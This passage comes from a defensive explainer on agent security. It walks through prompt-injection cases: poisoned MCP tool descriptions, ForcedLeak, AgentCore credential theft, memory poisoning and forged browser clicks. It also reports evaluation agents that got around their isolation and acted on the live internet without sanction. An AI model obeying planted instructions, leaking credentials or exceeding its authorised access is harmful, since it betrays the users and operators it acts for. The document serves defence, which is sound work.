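# Securing how AI agents use tools and permissions, beyond filtering their inputs and outputs

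## How an AI agent is built and where filters sit in it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and work from the results. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to a person, an agent can search a mailbox, query a database, edit files or pay a bill, using access that somebody has given it. An attacker who misleads an agent may therefore get it to leak a record or make a bank transfer, not just produce bad text. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as one of authorisation rather than content.

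Developers can defend an agent by monitoring its text or by restricting its actions. A content filter, also sold as a guardrail or an AI firewall, inspects text going into or out of a model and blocks or flags what looks dangerous. Restrictions on actions belong in the software around the model. Part of that software, the orchestration layer, builds the model's context, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and passes work between agents. Another part, the control layer, together with the systems it connects to, decides which actions the agent may take. In a crude agent, the control layer barely exists, and the software runs any tool call the model generates.

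### One turn of the loop

For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise today's messages and send the sales figures to a colleague. One of those messages could be from an attacker and contain an instruction to send the figures to a different address.

The orchestration layer first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes an optional search of a document database and an optional explicit reasoning step at this stage.

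The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it amounts to "list the messages received today". The model outputs this call as text and can't open the mailbox itself, so ordinary code parses the text and contacts the mail server, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

To get an answer from the mail server, the code needs a credential, typically an access token that the user granted when setting up the assistant. The server checks the token but not the reason for the request. If the token grants access to the whole mailbox and permission to send mail, every call has that full access, including calls that need almost none of it.

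The server returns the messages and the orchestration layer adds them to the context, which now contains both the user's request and the attacker's text. The loop repeats, and the model produces a second call, this time to send an email. If the attacker's instruction has worked, the address field holds the attacker's address. The code runs the call with the same token, so the mail server receives a valid request authenticated as the account owner.

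A developer can put a content filter at several points in this sequence:

| Point in the loop | Text a filter can scan | What matters but is not in that text |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | The request | What the agent's tools can reach |
| The model produces a tool call | The function name and arguments | Whether the address came from the user or from a stranger's email |
| The software runs the call | None | Which credential it uses, and what that credential permits |
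| The result returns to the context | The messages, if there is a filter here | Whether the user wants the agent to act on anything in them |
| The agent answers the user | The summary | Whether an email has already gone out |

The fourth row was an early gap in filtering. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) noted that some systems filtered what users typed but not the text the systems retrieved. Filtering retrieved text helps, but the third row stays empty no matter how many filters the developer adds.

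Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains why filtering inputs and outputs made sense for chatbots. A model without memory or tools takes one input and gives one output, so checking both covers it. With an agent, harm can come from a combination of actions that were each allowed. For example, an attacker could steal mail through an assistant using only its permissions to read and send mail. A filter that scans only the call to send the mail would classify it as a routine business email. A filter that received the whole conversation could compare the address with the user's request, but it would then be close to an action reviewer, which is a person or second model that approves or blocks each action before it runs.

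### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The attacker's message is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when it arrives in the user's own turn, and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads while working. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect kind. Until then, people had assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model. They showed that someone with no access to the system could plant text where an application would later retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chat service. They also warned that an assistant that reads and sends email could pass the injection on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm spreads.

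*Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024), by the programmer who coined "prompt injection", distinguishes two terms that many people use as synonyms. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer.

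The distinction matters for filters. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants text the model was trained to withhold. In the email example, the user is the victim, and sales figures are not forbidden text, so a filter that looks for weapons recipes or abuse would find nothing to block. The categories sometimes overlap, since a user can inject instructions directly into somebody else's application, and researchers don't all classify such cases the same way.

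### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language programs use to query databases, and many websites used to build their queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. If the visitor typed SQL, the database ran it. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a blank in it and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's input goes into the blank. The database then treats the input only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

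Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar, and a parser that can tell a command from a value. A language model has neither. It receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers mark passages with role tags that label their source, such as the user or a tool. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its tag. Because a model can override the tags, they don't separate instructions from data as reliably as a parameterised query does.

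Sources disagree on how far to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because experienced web developers hear "injection" and expect a complete fix, which may never exist. Narisetty and colleagues keep the comparison, grouping prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting as cases where data ended up running as commands. Their table lists what fixed each of these flaws and marks prompt injection as "open". They argue that structural changes succeeded where detection failed, since nobody solved SQL injection by getting better at recognising malicious queries, and conclude that agents need structural protection from outside the model. The two sources agree on the facts about models, and both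 the warning and the lesson from history seem right.

Even if models tracked the source of every sentence perfectly, another obstacle would remain, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that tool documentation is outside text that is supposed to change what the agent does. Similarly, if the colleague in the email example had written that morning to say they were on leave and the figures should go to their deputy, a good human assistant would comply. A flat rule against obeying anything in an email would therefore stop the attack but also block some legitimate work. Databases never had this difficulty, because websites don't need to run a visitor's surname as a command.

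### Three older ideas

David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as software with a bug to patch. The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which job. The email assistant has a worse version of this problem because it acts with the user's token while taking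 direction from anyone who can send the user an email. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a particular file and permits its use, so that a program writes debugging output only with the authority the user gave it for that purpose.

The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For the email request, the least set is permission to read one day's messages and to send one email to one address, but nobody knows this until the user has typed the request. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with phone apps, whose developers can declare permissions in advance because each app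 does a fixed set of things. An agent's needs change with each request, so a person or a program has to work out the permissions each time, when untrusted text may already be in the context.

The reference monitor is older still. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day failed on size alone, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. It is hard to see how a language model could meet these requirements. Christodorescu and colleagues add that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker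 can look for the other 1%. A short piece of code that compares each recipient with the addresses the user has approved could meet all three requirements, provided every outgoing email passes through it. Such code enforces the rule outside the model, so the rule holds whatever an attacker gets the model to attempt.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate means little by itself, because an agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero. Researchers therefore also report task completion, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes. The number of attempts matters too, because email is cheap to send in bulk. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent a hundred would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least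 once.

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. It provides 74 tools, which the agent can use to read and change each workplace's dummy data. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. It paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace. The office's 40 tasks and six goals made 240 pairs, and the four workplaces together made 629. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900.

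The attacker's text goes into placeholders in the data, at points that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read during its task. After the run, ordinary code compares the state of the simulated workplace before and after, checking, for example, whether an email went out and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judging it.

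AgentDojo has three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. If the email assistant sends the figures only to the colleague, that counts towards utility under attack. If it sends them to the attacker as well, that counts as a successful attack and a failure of utility under attack. If it sends nothing, neither score rises.

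A low attack success rate can also make a weak model look more secure than it is. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected this was because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request and seeing whether it can complete it.

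Wang and colleagues instead criticise benchmarks in general, because most of the tasks are fully specified in the user's prompt. A defence can therefore score well by cutting the agent off from what it reads, but it would then fail at work where the next step depends on the contents of a file. The message from the colleague on leave is an example.

The remaining distinction is between static and adaptive tests. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs or adjusts the attack to beat it, as a real attacker would try to do. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is still weak, and adaptive attacks have since broken defences with near-perfect static scores. Anderson made a related point in 1972 about "tiger teams",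 which organisations used to test their systems by trying to break in. If the team fails, the security of the system is still unknown.

AgentDojo was designed to let researchers add their own attacks. It is still heavily used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran it on 13 models from six providers. But Narisetty and colleagues reviewed defences that work outside the model and found that most of the headline security figures for these defences came from static tests, using AgentDojo's standard injections or a similar set.

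## Public cases of failure in tools, permissions and memory

Between April 2025 and October 2026, security firms published a series of attacks on commercial agents. Most began with planted text that a content filter might have caught, but the damage depended on other weaknesses, such as an outdated list of approved domains or a role with too many permissions. In one case, the attacker supplied no text.

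### Tools and outgoing data

An agent connects to MCP servers through software called a client. The client fetches each server's list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context, so that the model has the information it needs to use them. Whoever runs the server writes those descriptions. As Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out, a server can therefore influence the model before the agent has called any of its tools.

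*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes how an attacker's tool can change how an agent uses someone else's tool. The agent, such as the coding assistant Cursor or the Claude Desktop app, was connected to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to the attacker's server, which offered a trivial tool that returned a fact of the day. That tool's description contained instructions about the WhatsApp tool, and the agent followed them. When the user sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number instead and attached the user's chat history from its context. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent could read the messages just as the user could.

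The user had approved the attacker's tool based on a harmless description, which the server replaced the second time it launched. Some clients displayed a tool's description at installation but didn't tell the user when it changed. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the agent never called the attacker's tool. It sent the harmful call to the legitimate WhatsApp server, which had no reason to refuse it.

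Cursor and Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but in this case the confirmation box showed only the start of the message and a bare phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. A user could approve what looked like a short greeting without seeing the chat history that followed it.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server. The attacker needed only the target's WhatsApp number and sent the injection as an ordinary message. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The injection text from the first experiment did not work here, so the researchers had to adapt it. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, partly because of training and partly because the output is less prominent in the context. They presented both attacks as demonstrations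 and gave no success rates.

A content filter could have caught the first attack if it scanned tool descriptions at every launch. A filter on the user's input would have found nothing wrong. A filter on the outgoing message would have detected a lot of private conversation going to a phone number, which is suspicious but also looks like forwarding a chat. Ordinary code could have caught the change more reliably by comparing the current description with the one the user approved and asking for approval again if they differed. That check would do nothing against the second attack, where a rule about recipients would be more useful. Invariant Labs reported no fix from the makers of either client and advised users to be careful about connecting to untrusted servers. Its post also promoted its own MCP scanner and guardrail product, but the flaw in the clients exists regardless.

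In 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, the Salesforce platform that runs agents on a company's customer records. Companies can publish a Web-to-Lead form, through which members of the public submit their details and become sales leads in the same system. An attacker could put instructions in the form, and Agentforce would follow them when it processed the lead. In an example from ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the agent puts customers' email addresses in a link to an image on the attacker's server, so the request for the image sends the addresses to the attacker. Salesforce had a rule about where data could go, but it failed because nobody had kept it up to date.

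Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped that request. Such a policy lists the domains a web page may load material from, and the browser blocks all others. But the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it and receive whatever the agent sent there. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, quotes Noma as calling the domain "a trusted exfiltration channel".

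The enforcement code worked correctly in this case, but it enforced a bad list. Meeting Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor would not have revealed the mistake, because they cover the mechanism and not the accuracy of the policy. Rules outside the model need maintenance because a list of trusted domains can become wrong even if nobody edits it.

According to ThaiCERT, which rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, Noma reported it on 28 July 2025. Salesforce deployed its main fix on 8 September, and the case became public on 25 September. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs on its agents' output. Both repairs blocked ways for data to leave, but neither addressed what Noma had identified as the model's part in the failure, its inability to tell data from instructions.

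Researchers have since found more leaks through the same kind of form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, records that Capsule Security found ways to extract company data through public forms from both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies issued patches. Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, the security firm's index of its own work, lists another Agentforce leak through Web-to-Lead that needed no click from the victim.

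A filter on form submissions might have detected the instructions in ForcedLeak, since a sales enquiry has little reason to contain commands for an agent. A filter on the agent's output would have checked a link to a domain that had "salesforce" in its name and was on Salesforce's own approved list. The domain was for sale, but that information was in the domain registry, not in the text being filtered.

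### Permissions

An agent in a company's cloud usually acts through a role, a named set of permissions. Software running under the role receives temporary credentials, and anyone who holds those credentials can do whatever the role allows. Two security teams examined the roles in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, and both found that one agent's role gave extensive access to other agents.

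Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied AgentCore's starter toolkit, which lets a developer deploy an agent without setting up the infrastructure by hand. The toolkit creates the environment the agent runs in, a memory store, a place for the agent's packaged code and an execution role. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates the findings to 8 April 2026.

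The toolkit could have limited each role to the agent it was made for. Instead, the role's policy used wildcards, which match every resource of a given type. Unit 42 found that the role let an agent:

- read and alter the memories of every other agent in the account;
- download the packaged code of other agents, and of unrelated software in the same registry;
- start any other agent, including one with more privileges than its own;
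- use any code interpreter, a tool that runs programs for an agent.

The last permission creates a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem. A code interpreter has its own role, so a program an agent sends it runs with the interpreter's permissions. An agent without access to a sensitive database could therefore reach it through an interpreter that has access.

To read another agent's memories, an attacker still needed the memory store's identifier, which was hard to guess. But developers' packaged code could contain the identifiers, and the role gave access to all the packaged code. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, AgentCore's identifiers only named the memory store and did not grant access to it. The wildcard granted that access, so the memories were protected only by the obscurity of the identifiers, which was unsuited to the purpose.

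AWS agreed with the description of the role, telling Unit 42 that the automatically created roles have a flat permission structure, do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and recommended that customers write their own roles. Unit 42 had reported the problem on 17 November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on 28 January 2026.

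A warning is a weak fix for a dangerous default, because developers use a starter toolkit to avoid writing a policy themselves and have little reason to replace its role once the agent works in testing. A content filter could not have helped. The role was dangerous before anyone sent the agent a message, and its permissions never appear in the conversation.

Zenity's researchers then showed how an outsider could obtain such a role, in an attack called AgentCorruption that they published on 8 October 2026. According to Zenity Labs, the first stage used a single prompt to a public-facing agent to expose the agent's cloud identity and packaged code. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where a metadata service supplies the agent's temporary credentials. The researchers asked an agent in an ordinary chat to fetch those credentials and send them out, and it did.

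Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, reports that the researchers then moved the credentials to their own computer and called AWS directly, so they no longer needed the agent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, the default role's permissions covered all AgentCore agents in the same account and region. The researchers could find the other agents and download their code, call internal agents that were never meant to be public, read users' private conversations, change agents' memories and collect the keys to connected services. Cornelißen notes that only the first step was new, because a sentence in a chat was enough to start the attack, while cloud security teams had known the rest of the pattern for years.

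AWS addressed the access to credentials months before it narrowed the overly broad role, according to a Zenity timeline that Cornelißen reproduces. Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AWS moved newly deployed agents to a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires a session token and is harder to reach through a simple web request. In April it closed the first report as "informative". The role was still unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had narrowed it so that an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch stored secrets.

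The two companies disagree about whether this was a vulnerability. AWS called the findings "expected and documented behavior", and its documentation does warn that any code inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials. According to Eswar, AWS also stressed that access to another customer's account requires explicit authorisation. Zenity blamed the platform's isolation of agents, because any tool that could send outbound traffic could reach the credentials.

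Documenting a default doesn't make it safe, though AWS is right that the behaviour was documented, and the attack stayed within one customer's account. AWS eventually narrowed the role, which was the more important of the two repairs because it limits what a thief can do with the credentials if they are stolen despite the stricter metadata service. According to Eswar, AWS's own guidance is that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the user who invokes the agent. A public chatbot is invoked by anonymous visitors, so its role should have almost no privileges.

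A filter might have caught the opening request, because a customer has no ordinary reason to ask a support agent for its cloud credentials. The calls that followed went directly to AWS, so a filter on the conversation could not have caught them. They used valid credentials, and the role permitted them.

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports research that found a problem similar to Amazon's on Google's AI platform. A single editing permission was enough to create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

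Also in July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension from Anthropic that lets its Claude model work in the user's browser. Clicking certain elements on the claude.ai website starts one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension never checked whether the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could therefore forge a click, without any malicious text, and Claude for Chrome would treat it as a request from the user.

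The attack works only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension. OffSeq, a security site that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that the attacker can only choose among the nine tasks and can't write a prompt. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task before it can read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and 9.6 for users who had turned on "Act without asking", where the task runs silently. Manifold also found a second flaw that nobody could exploit remotely at the time, but that could remove the approval step if another flaw exposed it.

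Manifold reported both flaws on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day, according to TechRadar. The version that Anthropic released on 7 July, eight updates later, still had the vulnerable code. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed both reports as resolved, but OffSeq says Anthropic is tracking the forged clicks as part of a broader issue. Malwarebytes also relays the researchers' criticism that an earlier patch limited the requests other extensions could make without restricting which extensions could make them. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects any click generated by a program, but Anthropic had not shipped it when The Hacker News covered the case in July.

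A content filter could not have detected this attack, because the attacker chose the task but wrote none of its text, and the same task would have been harmless if the user had actually clicked. The only evidence of an attack was the origin of the click, which the browser records but the extension ignored.

### Memory

An injection in an email affects the agent while that email is in the context. If an attacker can get the same text into the agent's saved notes and conversations, it may come back in later sessions, after the original source has gone.

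AgentCorruption included an attack of this kind. Cornelißen describes how the researchers used the stolen credentials to write entries into other agents' long-term memory. Each entry was an instruction to consult a web address under the attacker's control before every answer and follow the instructions there. The entries would remain after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours. An attacker could later change the instructions at the web address without touching the memory again. To the user, the agent would still look like the company's usual one. *AgentCorruption* (2026), from the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it, describes the planted instructions as forwarding future conversations to the attacker.

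The agents trusted their memory because only their own software was supposed to write to it. But the default role let one agent's credentials change another agent's records. Unit 42 had found the same permission in the starter toolkit's role, and pointed out that it let any agent poison any other agent's state.

A filter on the conversation could not have detected the researchers writing these entries, because they used AWS's interface rather than a chat. A filter that scanned memories as they entered the context might have caught the entries, since they contained instructions. But many legitimate memories are instructions too. A support agent might have a note to check the company's status page before answering questions about an outage, and it may be hard to tell from the text alone whether such a note is legitimate or a planted one that names a plausible address. A provenance label, which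 records where a piece of data came from, would be more informative if it showed that a different agent's role had written the entry.

Narrowing the role makes such entries harder to plant, but it doesn't delete existing ones. An operator who suspects an intrusion therefore has to replace the stolen credentials and also inspect the agents' memories.

The demonstration shows that memory poisoning can work on a commercial platform, but it does not measure how reliably. Reliability depends on how often the software retrieves the planted entry and how often the model follows it once retrieved. An entry loaded into every conversation has many more chances to affect the agent than one retrieved only when a user asks about a related subject. An attack success rate for memory poisoning therefore means little unless the test specifies how entries get into memory and how the agent retrieves them.

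### Agents that exceeded their authority without an attacker

In an OpenAI incident in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In both cases some safeguards were reduced or switched off, so neither shows how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

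Bhushan contrasts the two cases. The British agents' environment already let them do more than the testers had authorised, so they did not have to escape from anything. This is the same gap between access and authority as in the AgentCore roles, but no outsider exploited it, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would have found none.

### How often attackers use indirect injection

The attacks above are evidence of what is possible, but poor evidence of how often such attacks happen. Invariant Labs, for instance, set up both the victim's agent and the attack. Constantin counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026, but that count measures how busy researchers were.

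Spcnet.it reports that nobody had observed an AgentCorruption attack in the wild. This is mildly reassuring at best, because an attack could have gone unrecognised. An attacker with a stolen role would have made calls that the role permitted, so an operator would have needed to notice valid credentials being used from the wrong place or for an unusual purpose.

Counts of incidents have the opposite weakness, because they can count researchers' demonstrations together with thefts. For example, the OECD entry on Agentforce and Copilot Studio classes the leaks as a direct harm and treats the vulnerabilities as exploited in practice, although it also credits a security company with discovering them.

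There is clearer evidence of attacks on the software around models by conventional means rather than indirect injection. Zenity Labs reports that attackers are exploiting a known permission flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that many applications use to reach language models, to take control of the whole server from an account with few privileges.

These cases justify concern about how much damage a successful indirect injection can do, but they don't establish how likely one is in ordinary use. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing what share of the emails, web pages and tool results that deployed agents read contain an injection, and what share of those injections achieve the attacker's goal. None of the cases provides either number. The first share could be high and the second low if attackers send crude injections in bulk, or the reverse if a few attackers choose their targets carefully.

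The table compares the cases that involved an attacker.

| Case | Layer | What failed | Fix | Could a content filter have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs: malicious tool description | Tools | Clients did not tell users that an approved description had changed | None reported | Yes, if it rescanned descriptions at every launch |
| Invariant Labs: malicious WhatsApp message | Tools | The model obeyed a stranger's message that a legitimate tool returned | None reported | Possibly, in the tool's result |
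| ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce | Outgoing data | The list of approved domains included an expired one | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted URLs | Possibly the instructions in the form, but not the expired domain |
| Unit 42: AgentCore starter toolkit | Permissions | The default role covered every agent in the account | A warning in the documentation and advice to write custom roles | No |
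| AgentCorruption: stolen credentials | Permissions | An agent gave away credentials whose role covered the account's other agents in the region | A stricter metadata service in February 2026 and a narrower role by 29 September | Possibly the opening request, but nothing after it |
| Claude for Chrome | Permissions | The extension did not check that a click came from the user | Not shipped as of July 2026 | No |
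| AgentCorruption: planted memories | Memory | One agent's role could change another agent's memory | A narrower role, though existing entries need separate removal | Not when the attacker wrote the entry, but possibly when the agent loaded it |

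## The case for filtering text

In five of the seven attacks in the table above, a content filter had some chance of detecting the attacker's text. People who favour filters consider that worthwhile because a company can add a filter to an agent it already runs, without redesigning the agent or waiting for a cloud provider to narrow a default role.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters are pattern rules. A word filter blocks listed words and phrases, while a regular expression matches text with a given format, such as 16 digits in groups of four. Rules are fast, and anyone can see why a rule was triggered. But a paraphrase or a misspelling gets past a word list, so the product described in Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* also offers "denied topics", which match text by meaning.

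Matching by meaning usually requires a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a score, typically from 0 to 1, and the software flags anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless text that the filter flags. Small classifiers add little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median times of 14 to 72 milliseconds for three filter models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

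A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave a model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the model's answer began with "Yes" rather than "No". Most classifiers never receive the user's request, so they can't make this comparison. But a judge costs more to run, and because it follows instructions itself, it gives attackers another target, as Biswas points out in *Confidently Wrong* (2026).

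Personal data detectors look for built-in types, such as names and phone numbers, and for patterns the company adds, such as its customer number format. The software can then block the text or mask the sensitive part.

### Where filters run

Developers who call a filter from their application's code can check text at any step of the agent's loop, but every team has to add those calls itself. A company can instead put the filter in a gateway, a server that all its traffic to language models passes through. According to *Configuring Azure AI Content Safety in Bifrost*, Maxim AI's guide to its own gateway, every application behind the gateway then gets the check without any change to its code. Cloud providers also build filters into the services that host models, and customers can turn them on in the settings.

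Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products in November 2026. Cloudflare's product, for example, flags prompt injection and personal data in traffic at the edge of its network.

Prompt Shields, a filter in Microsoft's Foundry service, looks for users who try to override an application's rules and for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Developers can block such text or annotate it, which records the detection but lets the text through. Foundry's filters scan the user's input and the final output. For agents, Microsoft also offers scans of tool calls and tool responses, both still in preview.

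Amazon Bedrock Guardrails combines several kinds of filter. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service usually starts by checking the input against all the customer's policies in parallel. If the input passes, the service checks the model's response, which it can replace or mask. In June 2026 AWS added a way to call individual checks at any step of an agent's loop (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*). These checks only return scores, and the developer's code determines how to respond. AWS also lets developers scan just the user's input and skip search results. Leaving those results unchecked would reopen the gap that Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023.

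Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of open classifiers with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Developers can download them after accepting a licence and run them on their own machines. The models take 512 tokens at a time, so the software has to split longer documents. Liu scored each document by its most suspicious segment.

### What filters add

The main practical argument for filtering is that security staff can put a filter in front of all of a company's agents. A large company may have hundreds of agents, written by different teams, and its security staff can't redesign the permissions of each one. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, promises to add filters "without rewriting a single agent", and Microsoft lets administrators require minimum filters for every model deployment in a subscription.

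Filters also work well against attacks that people copy and send in bulk, because a filter that recognises one malicious email will recognise identical copies. Even Blue41, a security company that argues for moving beyond filters, accepts that they work against blatant attempts, such as text telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Blocking these crude attacks leaves the security team with fewer incidents to investigate.

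When a new attack appears, a security team can add a pattern for it to the filter within hours, while retraining the agent's model would take far longer. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, but an update can change what the filter blocks in an application the customer has already tested, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

Each detection can also leave a record. Microsoft turns detections by Prompt Shields into alerts in its Defender security product, so analysts can see that somebody is probing an agent even when the probes fail. After removing false alarms, analysts could also use logs like these to measure what share of the text that agents read contains an injection, which they can't learn from the published attacks. AWS warns that blocked content can appear in logs as plain text, so the logs need protection too.

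Some harms are in the text itself, and a rule about actions would miss them. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the sales figures to a colleague, and the spreadsheet includes a column of customers' card numbers. The user requested the action, the agent has permission and the address is correct, so a check on recipients would approve the email. A filter for personal data could stop it. The same check would also approve an abusive reply from a support agent to the right customer, which a filter for abusive language could stop.

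Most defenders of filters recommend them as one part of defence in depth, which means using several layers so that an attack has to get through all of them. Microsoft recommends protections at several levels and says they do not guarantee absolute safety. TrueFoundry compares access control to a bouncer and filters to a metal detector, and says agents need both. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and a second layer misses 10% of those, only 0.5% get through both.

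That multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently, which is doubtful when both are text filters. Biswas tested three classifiers from two vendors and found that all three let through the same kind of injection, in which planted text changes how the model answers without containing anything harmful. A rule that checks recipients against an approved list makes a better second layer, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message. Wang and colleagues also found in their tests that text-based defences were efficient but gave no robust guarantee of security, which is another reason to add a second layer.

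### How accurate filters are

Liu's October 2026 comparison tested 15 open classifiers and two language-model judges on the text that agents read. Most earlier tests used collections of prompts or documents, whereas tool outputs are mostly records, lists and confirmations.

To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model or an attacker, which gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted the benchmark's attacks, repeated the calls and labelled as injected every output that changed. A second test used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. This test had 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 in which a product's name contained an attack.

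The table gives results for five of the classifiers. Liu measured false alarms at each classifier's default threshold, and misses after resetting the thresholds so that each classifier flagged 1% of harmless outputs.

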